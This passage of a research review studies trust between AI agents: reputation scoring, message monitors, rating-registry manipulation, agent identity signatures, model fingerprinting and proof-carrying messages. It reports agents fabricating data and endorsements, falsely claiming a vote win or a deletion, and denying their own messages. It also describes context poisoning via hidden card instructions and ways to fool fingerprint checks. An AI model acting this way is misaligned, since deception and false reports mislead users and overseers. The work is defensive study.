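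Nilayam and colleagues give higher break-even figures of 98%, 88% and 77%, but their measure misses some of the harm that final accuracy captures. They used the share of changed answers that were wrong after the first revision. For the larger Llama model, this share was 89% without an outsider and 90% with a dishonest one. But the agents changed their answers much more often with a dishonest outsider, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% to 40% of all answers.

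In a test with a dishonest GPT-4.1 agent among honest ones, a bare wrong answer did about as much harm as one with an elaborate false derivation. It seems an agent can mislead its peers just by sticking to a wrong answer.

An honest outsider also helped when a Llama team already had a dishonest member. On problems that every honest agent had answered correctly at first, at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer 31% of the time in the all-Llama team, and 6% of the time when the outsider replaced an honest Llama agent. The second figure includes the outsider's own answers, so if the outsider was harder to mislead, the drop overstates how well it protected the remaining Llama agent.

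### Scoring agents by their contribution

These debating agents had no record of who had been right before. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. The system then goes through the same steps for every question:

1. The agents answer, and in some versions they read each other's messages and revise.
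2. The system combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores.
3. A judge model marks the combined answer from −1 (misleading) to 1 (good).
4. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to the combined answer.
5. It updates each agent's score.

If the agents have talked to each other, the judge reads their messages and estimates the contributions. If they have not, the system can use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds an agent's answer to every possible group of the others' answers and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes in the mark. The update rule is:

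new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × mark)

Suppose three agents each have a score of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and the team's answer is wrong and gets a mark of −1:

| Agent | Contribution | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.47 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.49 |

Agent A contributed most to the wrong answer, so it loses the most influence. The rounds printed in the paper fit a slightly different rule, which subtracts an equal share from each contribution. C's score would rise to 0.52 under that rule, because C contributed less than a third of the mistake.

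Each round changes the scores only a little, but the changes add up. Suppose three dishonest agents and two honest ones all start at 0.5 and decide by weighted vote. If the dishonest agents share all the blame for each wrong answer equally, the honest pair outweighs them after six wrong answers, when each dishonest agent's score has fallen to 0.33. In an unweighted vote, the three would win whenever they agreed.

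With small Llama agents that did not talk to each other, using the scores was only 2 to 5.75 percentage points more accurate than weighting all agents equally, depending on the questions. When the agents talked first, a simple majority vote was more accurate than using the scores on one set of maths problems, even though three of the five agents were dishonest. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the honest agents sometimes persuaded the dishonest ones to give the right answer.

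### Scoring messages by attention

The monitor built by He and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, checks each message for six faults: false facts, bad logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing. It passes the message through a language model and records the attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each word. Different faults produce different patterns in these weights. For each fault, a simple statistical model uses the pattern to estimate the probability that the message has that fault.

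The monitor blocks a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds a threshold. The researchers set each threshold to maximise this sum:

bad messages caught + good messages passed − good messages blocked − bad messages passed

Each term is a rate. Every bad message is either caught or passed, and every good one is either passed or blocked, so the sum is twice the difference between the share of bad messages caught and the share of good messages blocked. A threshold that catches 90% of bad messages and blocks 10% of good ones therefore scores higher than one that catches 95% and blocks 25%.

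This rule ignores how common bad messages are. If 50 of 1,000 messages are bad, the better of those two thresholds blocks 45 bad messages and 95 good ones. An operator with mostly honest agents might prefer a higher threshold.

If the monitor keeps flagging one agent's messages, the operator can restrict or isolate that agent. The researchers report that the system makes teams significantly more robust to malicious messages. The system blocks messages rather than weighting votes, so this benefit is not comparable to a gain over unweighted voting.

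In the researchers' tests, attention patterns separated good messages from bad ones more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings of the same messages did. But attention patterns can't show whether a shop has issued a refund, because a false report of a refund can be relevant, logical and well written.

### MiniRep: checking the current answer too

An agent with a good record can still lie about the next question. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maths problem that asks for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), while three dishonest agents with high reputations give (3, 1). If each dishonest agent has a weight of 0.9 and each honest one 0.35, the wrong answer wins 2.7 to 2.45.

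MiniRep bases each agent's initial weight on its past record, then adjusts that weight for the current answer. It raises the weight of answers that other agents support and that a small verifier model rates as correct. It lowers the weight of agents whose messages look manipulative, for example because they contain instructions to other agents. It then caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model, selects some of the agents and combines their answers. Finally, it updates every agent's record.

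If the cap is 1.0 and the three dishonest agents share a model, their combined weight falls from 2.7 to 1.0. If the honest agents run on three other models, in groups of three, two and two, their combined weights are 1.05, 0.70 and 0.70. The cap lowers the first to 1.0, so the right answer wins by 2.4 to 1.0. The cap also reduces the damage from correlated errors among honest copies of one model.

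On a set of competition maths problems, MiniRep was right 66.75% of the time without dishonest agents and 61.95% with them. The best of the alternatives, which included an unweighted majority vote, scored 59.25% and 54.37%. MiniRep therefore beat unweighted voting by at least 7.5 percentage points in both cases. On the other tasks, its results without dishonest agents were mixed.

The cap works only if the system knows which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this information, and mention the public ERC-8004 registry as an example. If an operator can register ten copies of one model as ten different models, the cap does nothing.

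### How reputation scores fail

A reputation score depends on how accurately the judge marks answers. In the example with agents A, B and C, a judge that mistook the wrong answer for a good one would have raised A's score to 0.56, giving A's next mistake more weight. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with a small Llama model, their best team's accuracy on maths problems fell by 54%. GPT-4o mini was a poor judge of computer code, though, and often gave full marks to faulty programs even when it had a correct solution and a set of tests to compare them with. Teams that used the resulting reputation scores solved 12% to 16% of the coding problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion.

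Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge strong enough to grade the answers might do better by answering the questions itself. This objection is weaker for claims that are easy to check later. For example, even a buyer's agent that is not very capable can reliably judge a shop's claim about a refund by checking whether the money arrived.

MiniRep needs no answer key because it relies partly on agreement between agents, but this means that when most of the honest agents share a mistake, it can reward them and penalise the one agent that was right. An honest agent that knows a fact nobody else has seen could lose influence in the same way. MiniRep also benefits from having several agents answer the same question, whereas a shopper's agent usually has only the shop's own claims about its stock.

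Newcomers have no record, so the system has to assign them a starting score, and any starting score has drawbacks. In *Agent Bazaar*, a dishonest seller whose score has fallen to 0.3 can return under a new identity at 0.8 for free. If newcomers started at 0.3, the seller would gain nothing by returning, but honest newcomers would look like known cheats and might never get the sales they need to improve their scores. Charging for each new identity would make a seller that returns repeatedly pay more than an honest seller that enters once. A deposit, as in the warranty experiment, protects buyers from a seller's first sale onwards because it does not depend on a record.

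The same weakness affects votes. With a starting score of 0.5, four new agents have a combined weight of 2.0 and can outvote two established agents with scores of 0.9. One operator may control all four and run them on different models, so a cap on each model would not necessarily stop them.

An agent can also behave well until its score is high and then start cheating. A score based on a long record falls only slowly after that. *Agent Bazaar*'s score falls faster because it counts only the last ten votes, but a seller that cheats on every tenth sale can keep a score of 0.9 indefinitely, which is higher than an honest newcomer's. A seller about to leave the market has no future sales to lose, so in Mittal's market-for-lemons model, its penalty for being caught falls to zero. This fits the GPT-4o sellers' plans to cheat at the end.

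Most simple scores also ignore the value of each deal. By the counting rule in the theory section, a seller that has honestly sold 50 cables for $5 each has an estimated reliability of 51/52, or 98%. It can then take $2,000 for a laptop it does not have, eight times its total revenue from the cables. A buyer's agent could guard against this by counting only past sales of similar value, or by asking for a deposit of more than $2,000.

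## Observations of working multi-agent systems

Researchers can also watch agents that already work together on real tasks, such as maintaining software or raising money for charity. Most of these agents' mistakes are unscripted, so observers find errors that no one had thought to test for, such as an agent making up data and later forgetting that it did.

Observation is a poor way to measure calibration. Nobody can rerun the same week with a different name on a message, so it is hard to tell why a listener believed it. Observers also rarely know how many claims agents accepted without trouble, so a list of mistakes doesn't show what share of accepted claims were false. If ten claims out of 1,000 accepted were false, 99% were true and accepting them was probably sensible, but if agents accepted only 20, half were false.

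### Ten claims to have fixed a fault

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, avoided this problem by rechecking every claim of one kind that a speaker had made. They studied AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents work on problems together. The account azone_god maintains the shared software and tells all the agents which repairs have passed. From 31 August to 12 October 2026, it sent 179 announcements, which reported 18 different successes. Eight were about how the system behaved, which nobody can confirm by reading the code. The other ten were about changes to the code itself, such as a new check on incoming data.

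Lei and Lei applied three fixed rules to each of the ten claims:

| Test | Claims that passed |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the named file at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The named file contains the new protection | 6 of 10 |
| The announcement gives both a file and a type of protection, so that another agent could look for it | 8 of 10 |

The second test comes closest to checking whether a claim was true, and four of the ten claims failed it. In two cases the protection existed, but in a different file from the one named. In another it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search did not cover. For the fourth, Lei and Lei list the protection as present in the named file after all, and say that they cannot reproduce the failure. The protection therefore existed somewhere for all ten claims, and the three failures they could explain concerned its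 location. But they never ran the code, so even the six claims that passed may describe repairs that do not work.

The timestamp test is hard to interpret. An honest agent repairs a file before announcing the repair, so the file's timestamp would be earlier than the announcement. A claim can therefore fail the test because the repair had already been made.

Ten claims are also very few. By the counting rule from the theory section, six true claims out of ten give an estimate of 58%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Lei and Lei point out that they checked every such claim on the platform, but a listener that wants to predict the next claim still faces this uncertainty. Lei and Lei also did the checking themselves, and they describe the speaker, azone_god, as an account that the human author operates and their other two accounts as running on language models. The study may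 therefore measure a person's record-keeping as much as an agent's reliability.

How much a wrong file name matters depends on what the listener wants to do. The error doesn't affect an agent that only needs to know that a protection exists, but an agent that has to change the protection will open the wrong file and may conclude that the protection is missing.

### A public registry of identities and ratings

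AITRAP's agents at least know who is speaking to them. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard meant for agents that have never met and belong to different organisations. It stores information about them on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. The standard has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file in which its owner describes it and lists its services.
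- The Reputation Registry holds ratings from clients. Each rating is a number with up to two tags that name what it measures.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task and loses a deposit if the check proves wrong.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three, so agents could rely only on owners' descriptions and clients' ratings.

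By May, owners had registered 173,473 agents, most of which were placeholders. Only about 12,000 (7%) had a valid file that listed at least one service, including 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. Many descriptions were copies, with only 14,530 different texts among 98,702 agents.

Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, examined the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum and found that many more were registered than used. Only 67 listed a service, and 628 had a rating. Ten wallets owned just over half of the agents, and a single client had written 66% of the ratings. Registrations have kept growing since. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, and warns that single-use addresses and bulk registration inflate the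 number.

The ratings are hard to use because they have no common scale. The standard lets a client record a star rating, a response time or an agent's revenue in the same field. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Even ratings with the same tag can differ in scale. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 but went up to 100, apparently because some clients scored out of five and others out of a hundred.

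The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can open a new wallet and rate it from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for this by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Where ratings cluster | At 100, with a few near 0 | Between 70 and 80 | At 100 and near 0 |
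| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that flagged reviewers wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Shared funding does not prove that one person controls the wallets, because a platform might fund its users' wallets. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, which looks automated. All 29,444 ratings on BNB Smart Chain came from 76 reviewers.

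Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Sellers praising themselves cannot explain the drop, so some of these reviewers may have been attacking rivals or merely generating activity.

Changing a score is also very cheap. The field accepts enormous positive or negative numbers, so one rating can move a plain average anywhere. To move an average of m over n ratings to a target t, a client submits:

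rating needed = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack. On each blockchain, though, the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, counting only those that Xiong and colleagues could trace to one agent.

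The standard's designers warn against using the plain average and expect outside services to identify trustworthy reviewers. Xiong and colleagues reply that such services have yet to emerge at scale and would have to work from the same ratings. Their audit covers the information available to agents, not how agents use it, so we don't know how many have relied on a bad score. An agent that used the plain average would be relying mostly on ratings with no recorded transaction behind them.

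### False claims that spread between developers' models

The AI Village comes closer to showing whether agents believe each other. The research project AI Digest gives each agent a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and sets them all an open-ended goal. The agents run on models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the events "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen but not how often. The Village has only one copy of each model, and each copy accumulates its own memory, so an odd habit may belong to that copy and not to the model in general.

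In spring 2025, a group of agents was trying to organise a live event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Every other agent came to believe the list existed, including those on Anthropic's and Google's models, and the group lost more than eight hours. When o3 couldn't find real data, it had a habit of writing plausible placeholders and then forgetting they were fake. It may therefore have been sincere, which would have made the error harder to spot from its messages. The project's organisers removed o3 after it had spread false information for months.

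An agent can also accept another agent's false claim despite having evidence against it. In October 2025, the agents built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet told the group that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Opus had understood its own rejection correctly, and its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim. But it later wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky discovered this by comparing the agents' emails with their memories and the charity's replies.

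GPT-5 made similar claims in its emails, so the error spread from one developer's model to another's. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in the same group, but its seven emails were truthful. Trust in Sonnet only partly explains what happened. In a later campaign for a puzzle game, the Claude agents invented endorsements even though no colleague had made a misleading claim first. They may have repeated the Heifer story more because it made a better pitch than because they trusted Sonnet.

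Gemini's reports about its own computer were less reliable. It kept misclicking and reported that the software was broken, and other agents began to doubt their own computers.

In March 2026 the agents played a game in which they built a computer game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur because of the white space in a script GPT-5 had written. According to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, DeepSeek-V3.2 had assigned the letters E and G to the irregular gaps and read the result as a hidden signature. Every other agent went along with the accusation, and GPT-5 was out of the game for the day. GPT-5 apologised, although the organisers knew from the secret dice rolls that it had never been a saboteur.

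Some of the other agents may have voted GPT-5 out to be safe, without believing DeepSeek. But Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, found that agents often treated their own agreement as evidence.

In the Hugging Face incident described in the first section, OpenAI's agents similarly cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Unlike the Village's agents, they all came from the same developer.

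### Claims that agents checked

Agents in the Village sometimes caught each other's errors by checking the source. While o3 was leading the event team, viewers urged the agents to hold a public vote on whether it should stay in charge. Without checking the votes, o3 announced that it had won. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked them and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. Sonnet corrected the claim even though it had earlier voted to keep o3, and o3 then gave up the position.

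A newcomer can also notice what a group has stopped checking. According to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, when Claude Haiku 4.5 joined in October 2025, it immediately found that the link everyone had been using for a shared spreadsheet was broken. The agents then discovered that they had separate file systems, so one agent could truthfully report creating a file that did not exist on the others' computers.

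In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe similar checks between agents that shared a model. In February 2026 they gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Four agents ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The two groups were on separate chat servers, and the detailed cases of agents weighing each other's claims come from Doug and Mira, so those cases cannot show how an agent treats another developer's model.

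Doug had learned to download research papers and told Mira how to do it. Mira tried the method and noticed that the downloaded file was only 1.9 kilobytes. It opened the file and found a human-verification page. Doug then suggested another address, which worked. Doug's first instructions had worked for Doug but not for Mira, and Mira found this out by testing them instead of accepting or rejecting them outright.

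On another occasion, a researcher separately asked both agents to move a file. Mira did so and Doug refused. When the agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and cited the matching requests it had received. Mira accepted the warning and said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the agreement may not have changed what Mira would do next time.

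The two agents also reached a correct conclusion from weak evidence. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over his chat account. Both agents suspected a trick and messaged Andy's chat account to ask him to confirm his identity, which he did. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer, so the reply was almost worthless as evidence. Each agent was then reassured by the other's agreement, and one called it "good redundancy", although both were relying on the same account.

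A Kimi agent called Ash shows why reports of finished work need a separate check. A researcher asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone, but Shapira and colleagues found that the email was still recoverable. Another agent that relied on Ash's report would have treated the secret as safe.

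An agent that remembers past errors also has to remember who made them. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a first-hand account of the Village's bloggers, reports that the Claude agents were bad at telling each other apart. For example, Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village when it wasn't, apparently copying Opus 4.5's introduction. If an agent confuses Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5, it may blame one for the other's mistakes, and remembering those mistakes will then make its judgement of both less accurate.

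Agents can also doubt good evidence when another agent confidently contradicts it. During the sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a routine chat message that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied writing the message. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt the logs. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for spreading unverified information. A signed record of the chat would have been harder to dispute, but it would have helped only if the agents had trusted it over Sonnet's denial.

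## Technical tests of identity and provenance signals

A signature on a message proves that whoever holds a certain key signed exactly that text. Other provenance signals can indicate which model an agent probably runs on, or show that a particular event took place. A listener usually wants to know something else, which is whether the claim in the message is true. The table orders the signals by how close they come to that:

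| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The holder of a key published this card | Who holds the key, and whether the card is accurate |
| Agent Name Service | The operator controls a domain and declared a version | Which model runs behind it |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Which known model the agent most resembles | Whether another model is imitating it |
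| Proof-Carrying Message | A separate service recorded an event | Whether the result still holds |

### Signed agent cards

Agents use A2A agent cards to find out where to send work, which makes the cards a good target for attackers. Ghumare describes two attacks. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, where another agent's model reads them.

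Ghumare also sets out how a publisher can sign its card:

1. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that any program gets the same bytes from the same card.
2. It signs those bytes with its private key. It adds the signature to the card, with the key's name and a web address for the matching public key.
3. The client downloads the card, puts it into the same standard form and fetches the public key.
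4. The client checks the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the card since the publisher signed it.

Publishers don't have to sign their cards, and clients don't have to check the signatures. In the agent framework AG2, for example, the publisher has to turn on signing and the client has to turn on verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

The signature check stops shadowing only if the client knows whose key to expect. An impostor can sign the copied card with its own key and give the address of the matching public key, and the signature will be valid. Ghumare therefore advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key. A signature also doesn't prevent context poisoning when the publisher itself wrote the hidden instructions.

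### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's key to a web domain. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company's payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a similar-looking domain with a valid web certificate, and the payment agent has to tell the two apart. Registration works like this:

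1. The operator applies with a domain and a version number, such as support.example.com, version 1.5.0.
2. A registration authority makes the operator prove that it controls the domain, for example by publishing a given value there.
3. The operator gets two certificates. One covers the domain and stays the same when the software changes. The other covers this version only.
4. The authority adds the registration to a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.
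5. A client decides how much to check. At the lowest level it checks the ordinary web certificate. It can also compare that certificate with a record in the domain name system, and at the highest level it checks the log as well.

The log computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry. It then hashes these codes together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one code is left, which the log's operator signs. Changing any old entry would change that final code. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

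ANS solves only part of the $50,000 problem. The attacker controls the similar-looking domain, so it can pass the domain check and register an agent there. The payment agent still has to know the supplier's real domain. Including a company's legal identifier in the registration would help, but it is optional.

Courtney and colleagues also describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires a new version number for every change to an agent's software. A listener could restart its estimate of the agent's reliability whenever that number changes, which the theory section showed it needs to do. But this works only if the operator declares the change. Monitoring services compare an agent's public records with the log, so they can miss a change of model that leaves those records the same. The draft leaves proof of which software is running to future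 work.

Agent Name Service (ANS) is also still at an early stage. The project's own page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as drafts and leaves what a verified agent may do up to each application.

### Honest signatures on false claims

Suppose a shop's agent signs every message it sends. It would sign "we have refunded you" whether or not the shop had paid, so the signature gives the buyer's agent no evidence about the refund (its likelihood ratio is 1).

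A valid signature can still help indirectly, by letting the listener judge a claim by the right sender's record. Suppose 95% of this shop's claims are true, but impostors send 20% of the messages that carry its name, and all their claims are false. A claim in an unsigned message then has a 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 probability of being true, compared with 0.95 for one with the shop's valid signature. The 19-point gain comes entirely from excluding impostors, because the shop also signs the 5% of its own claims that are false.

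Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, tested whether signed A2A cards protect against dishonest senders. He wrote 712 false messages between agents and passed them to a simulated receiver that checked the sender's card. The receiver accepted all 712, because the cards correctly identified the senders but did not show whether their messages were true.

### Asking an agent which model it runs on

One way to identify the model behind an agent is to ask the agent. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that were attacking decoy computer systems. One decoy offered passwords and keys but required every visitor to name its model while connecting, as if this were a normal part of the protocol. Agents usually named their model and their harness, the program that supplies a model's tools and runs its commands.

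The decoys also prompted agents to write short records, such as a note explaining a change. If an agent's declared name passed some basic checks, the system used it. Otherwise, it compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. The combined method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases. Some of those answers came from writing style, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents name themselves correctly.

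An agent can also be wrong about which model it runs on without meaning to deceive, like the models that told Lehr and colleagues they were Claude 2.0. An operator can also tell its agent to lie. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the declared names became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A tester can give an agent tasks that different models handle differently, instead of relying on what the agent says about its identity. The tester first runs the tasks many times on known models to build a fingerprint of each one, then gives the unknown agent the same tasks and looks for the closest match.

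*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions with no right answer to tell models apart. Asked to choose an African animal from a list, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the giraffe in all 20 trials, Kimi K2.6 chose the lion in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice. If an agent is equally likely beforehand to be GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, answering "giraffe" makes it about ten times as likely to be GPT-5.6 Luna. Two independent questions like this would raise the odds to about 100 to 1. The wording matters a lot. When asked which animal best symbolises Africa, all four models tested always chose the lion, so their answers did not distinguish them.

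In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) had agents copy awkward strings of characters into a tool. Models divide text into tokens differently, so some add a stray space or make another small mistake, and the tool rejects the input. The mistake points to a family of models, and how the agent tries to fix it narrows the choice further. The first mistake alone could not distinguish the small Llama 3 model from the large one, but the repairs identified the right one 93% of the time.

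In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three pairs of programming tasks. Their method, LIDAR, records whether an agent checks its changes, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the instructions conflict with the tests.

| Study | Evidence | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (LIDAR) | Behaviour on coding tasks | 24 | 91.4% to 98.9%, depending on the harness |
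| Zhao and colleagues | Copying mistakes and repairs | 6 | 92.8% with 10 tests, 96.0% with 50 |
| Yan and colleagues | Multiple-choice preferences | 25 | 99.0% with 10 questions |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Declared names and writing style | 15 | 90% to 92% |

These figures don't show which method is best, because each study used different models. Guessing would be right 17% of the time with six models and 4% with 25.

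The accuracies in the table also apply only when the speaker runs on a model the tester has already fingerprinted. When LIDAR also had to recognise unfamiliar models from the same families, its balanced accuracy, which gives familiar and unfamiliar models equal weight, was about 80%. If it were right 80% of the time about each group, and 5% of 1,000 agents ran on an unfamiliar model, it would correctly flag 40 of those 50 agents and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950, so only 17% of its warnings would be correct.

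LIDAR and AgentTrace require control over the tested agent's tasks and a view of its tool calls. A company can arrange that for a model it rents, but a buyer's agent can't for a shop's agent. Multiple-choice tests need only the agent's answers, so they could work between agents that lack this access to each other.

Yan and colleagues designed a set of questions that a website can use to identify the model behind a visiting agent. The website presents the questions as a test the agent must pass to continue. With four agent programs and seven models, this method identified the right model 99.7% of the time from 30 answers. A dishonest shop could then choose an attack that works on that model. It could also cheat only the buyers least likely to notice, since models differed widely in how well they resisted such attacks in the marketplace simulation by Bansal and colleagues.

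### How a speaker could imitate another model

The crudest way for an agent to hide its identity is to use a false name. Zhao and colleagues told five open-weight models to claim to be GPT-4o and hide their real identity. A method based on writing style identified only 30% of the agents correctly, mostly because it mistook the impostors for GPT-4o. AgentTrace still identified 96%. Pasquini and colleagues found that writing style remained useful when agents lied about their names, perhaps because the researchers' decoys required longer passages of text.

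GhostPrint, a study cited by Wang and colleagues, shows that a provider can train a weaker model to reproduce another model's fingerprint. An operator could also pass the test questions to the expensive model it claims to use and handle everything else with a cheaper one. For a multiple-choice test, it could look up the expensive model's usual answers instead of querying the model. Yan and colleagues have put their reference answers online.

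Imitation should be harder when the test looks like ordinary work and the tester repeats it without warning, because the operator then doesn't know when to switch models. But a match is only evidence about behaviour. Wang and colleagues distinguish such evidence from attestation, which would prove what is running on the other company's computers.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the protocol that Ghosh proposed in October 2026, moves the question from the speaker to the event. In his example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A says that Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. Normally B would have only A's word for all of this. With PCM, the exchange works as follows:

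1. A's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that A does not control. The signer records each call in a log like the one ANS uses.
2. For important calls, another program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. The signer marks these results differently from results that A reports itself.
3. A attaches the records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message.
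4. B checks the records and signatures against keys it already trusts, without contacting anyone.
5. B marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on A's own report can never be proven.

When A sends the request with the record of Alice's approval, B accepts it. If A adds that the tests passed but attaches no record, B marks that claim as unproven. If A asks for $500, B rejects the request because it exceeds Alice's limit. B can still give an unproven claim some credibility if A's past claims have been reliable.

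Signing records is easier than matching them to claims. An agent chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then truthfully report that she approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft of PCM accepted such a report. The current version also requires records that identify the tool call Alice approved, and it can check whether her approval covers the present request.

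### How well PCM worked

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs of the software, including the 712 false ones. For comparison, he wrote simplified versions of other protocols from their specifications:

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Signed agent card | 712 |
| Signed payment authorisations (the AP2 protocol) | 504 |
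| AP2, a public log and message signatures together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages and marked the other 76 as unproven. The ten it accepted all relied on evidence that was real but out of date. In five, a set of tests had passed, but somebody then changed the code and the tests failed. In the other five, the agent had written a file and later overwritten it. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old records or, for a file, by checking that its own copy matches the one in the claim.

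PCM fully accepted 69 of 83 honest messages. It accepted another 12 with a warning because they proved that a person had approved something, but not that the approval covered the current request. It rejected the other two. In both cases, the agent had reached the server it named, but PCM treated the server's "page not found" reply as a failure.

PCM accepted 1.4% of the false messages, but this is not an estimate of how often it would fail in a real market, because Ghosh designed the protocol, the lies and the comparisons himself, and the lies mostly concern things that PCM can check. The results do show that the other protocols lacked a rule for deciding whether a record supports a particular claim. Three of them together still accepted half of the lies.

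Once set up, the system adds little overhead. Checking a message takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim is 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, or 7 to 13 times its size without the evidence, and the sender waits about a second for the log to update. Setup takes more effort, because each company has to route its agents' work through a signer and decide whose signers to trust.

Who runs the signer matters most when agents from different companies deal with each other. If the shop runs it, the signer protects a buyer against a shop agent that is mistaken or hijacked, but not against a dishonest shop, because whoever controls the signer's key can create false records. To guard against a dishonest shop, the buyer needs a signer run by someone else, such as a payment company.

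### Claims that PCM cannot prove

The current version covers four kinds of claim: that a set of tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent connected to a server, and that the agent wrote a file. It doesn't cover most of what the shop's agent said about the coffee machine in the first section.

PCM can show that the agent contacted the server with the stock database, but not that the machine is in stock. It can also show that Alice approved a refund, but it has no claim type for stating that the money was sent. Developers could add one, since a separate service can record payments.

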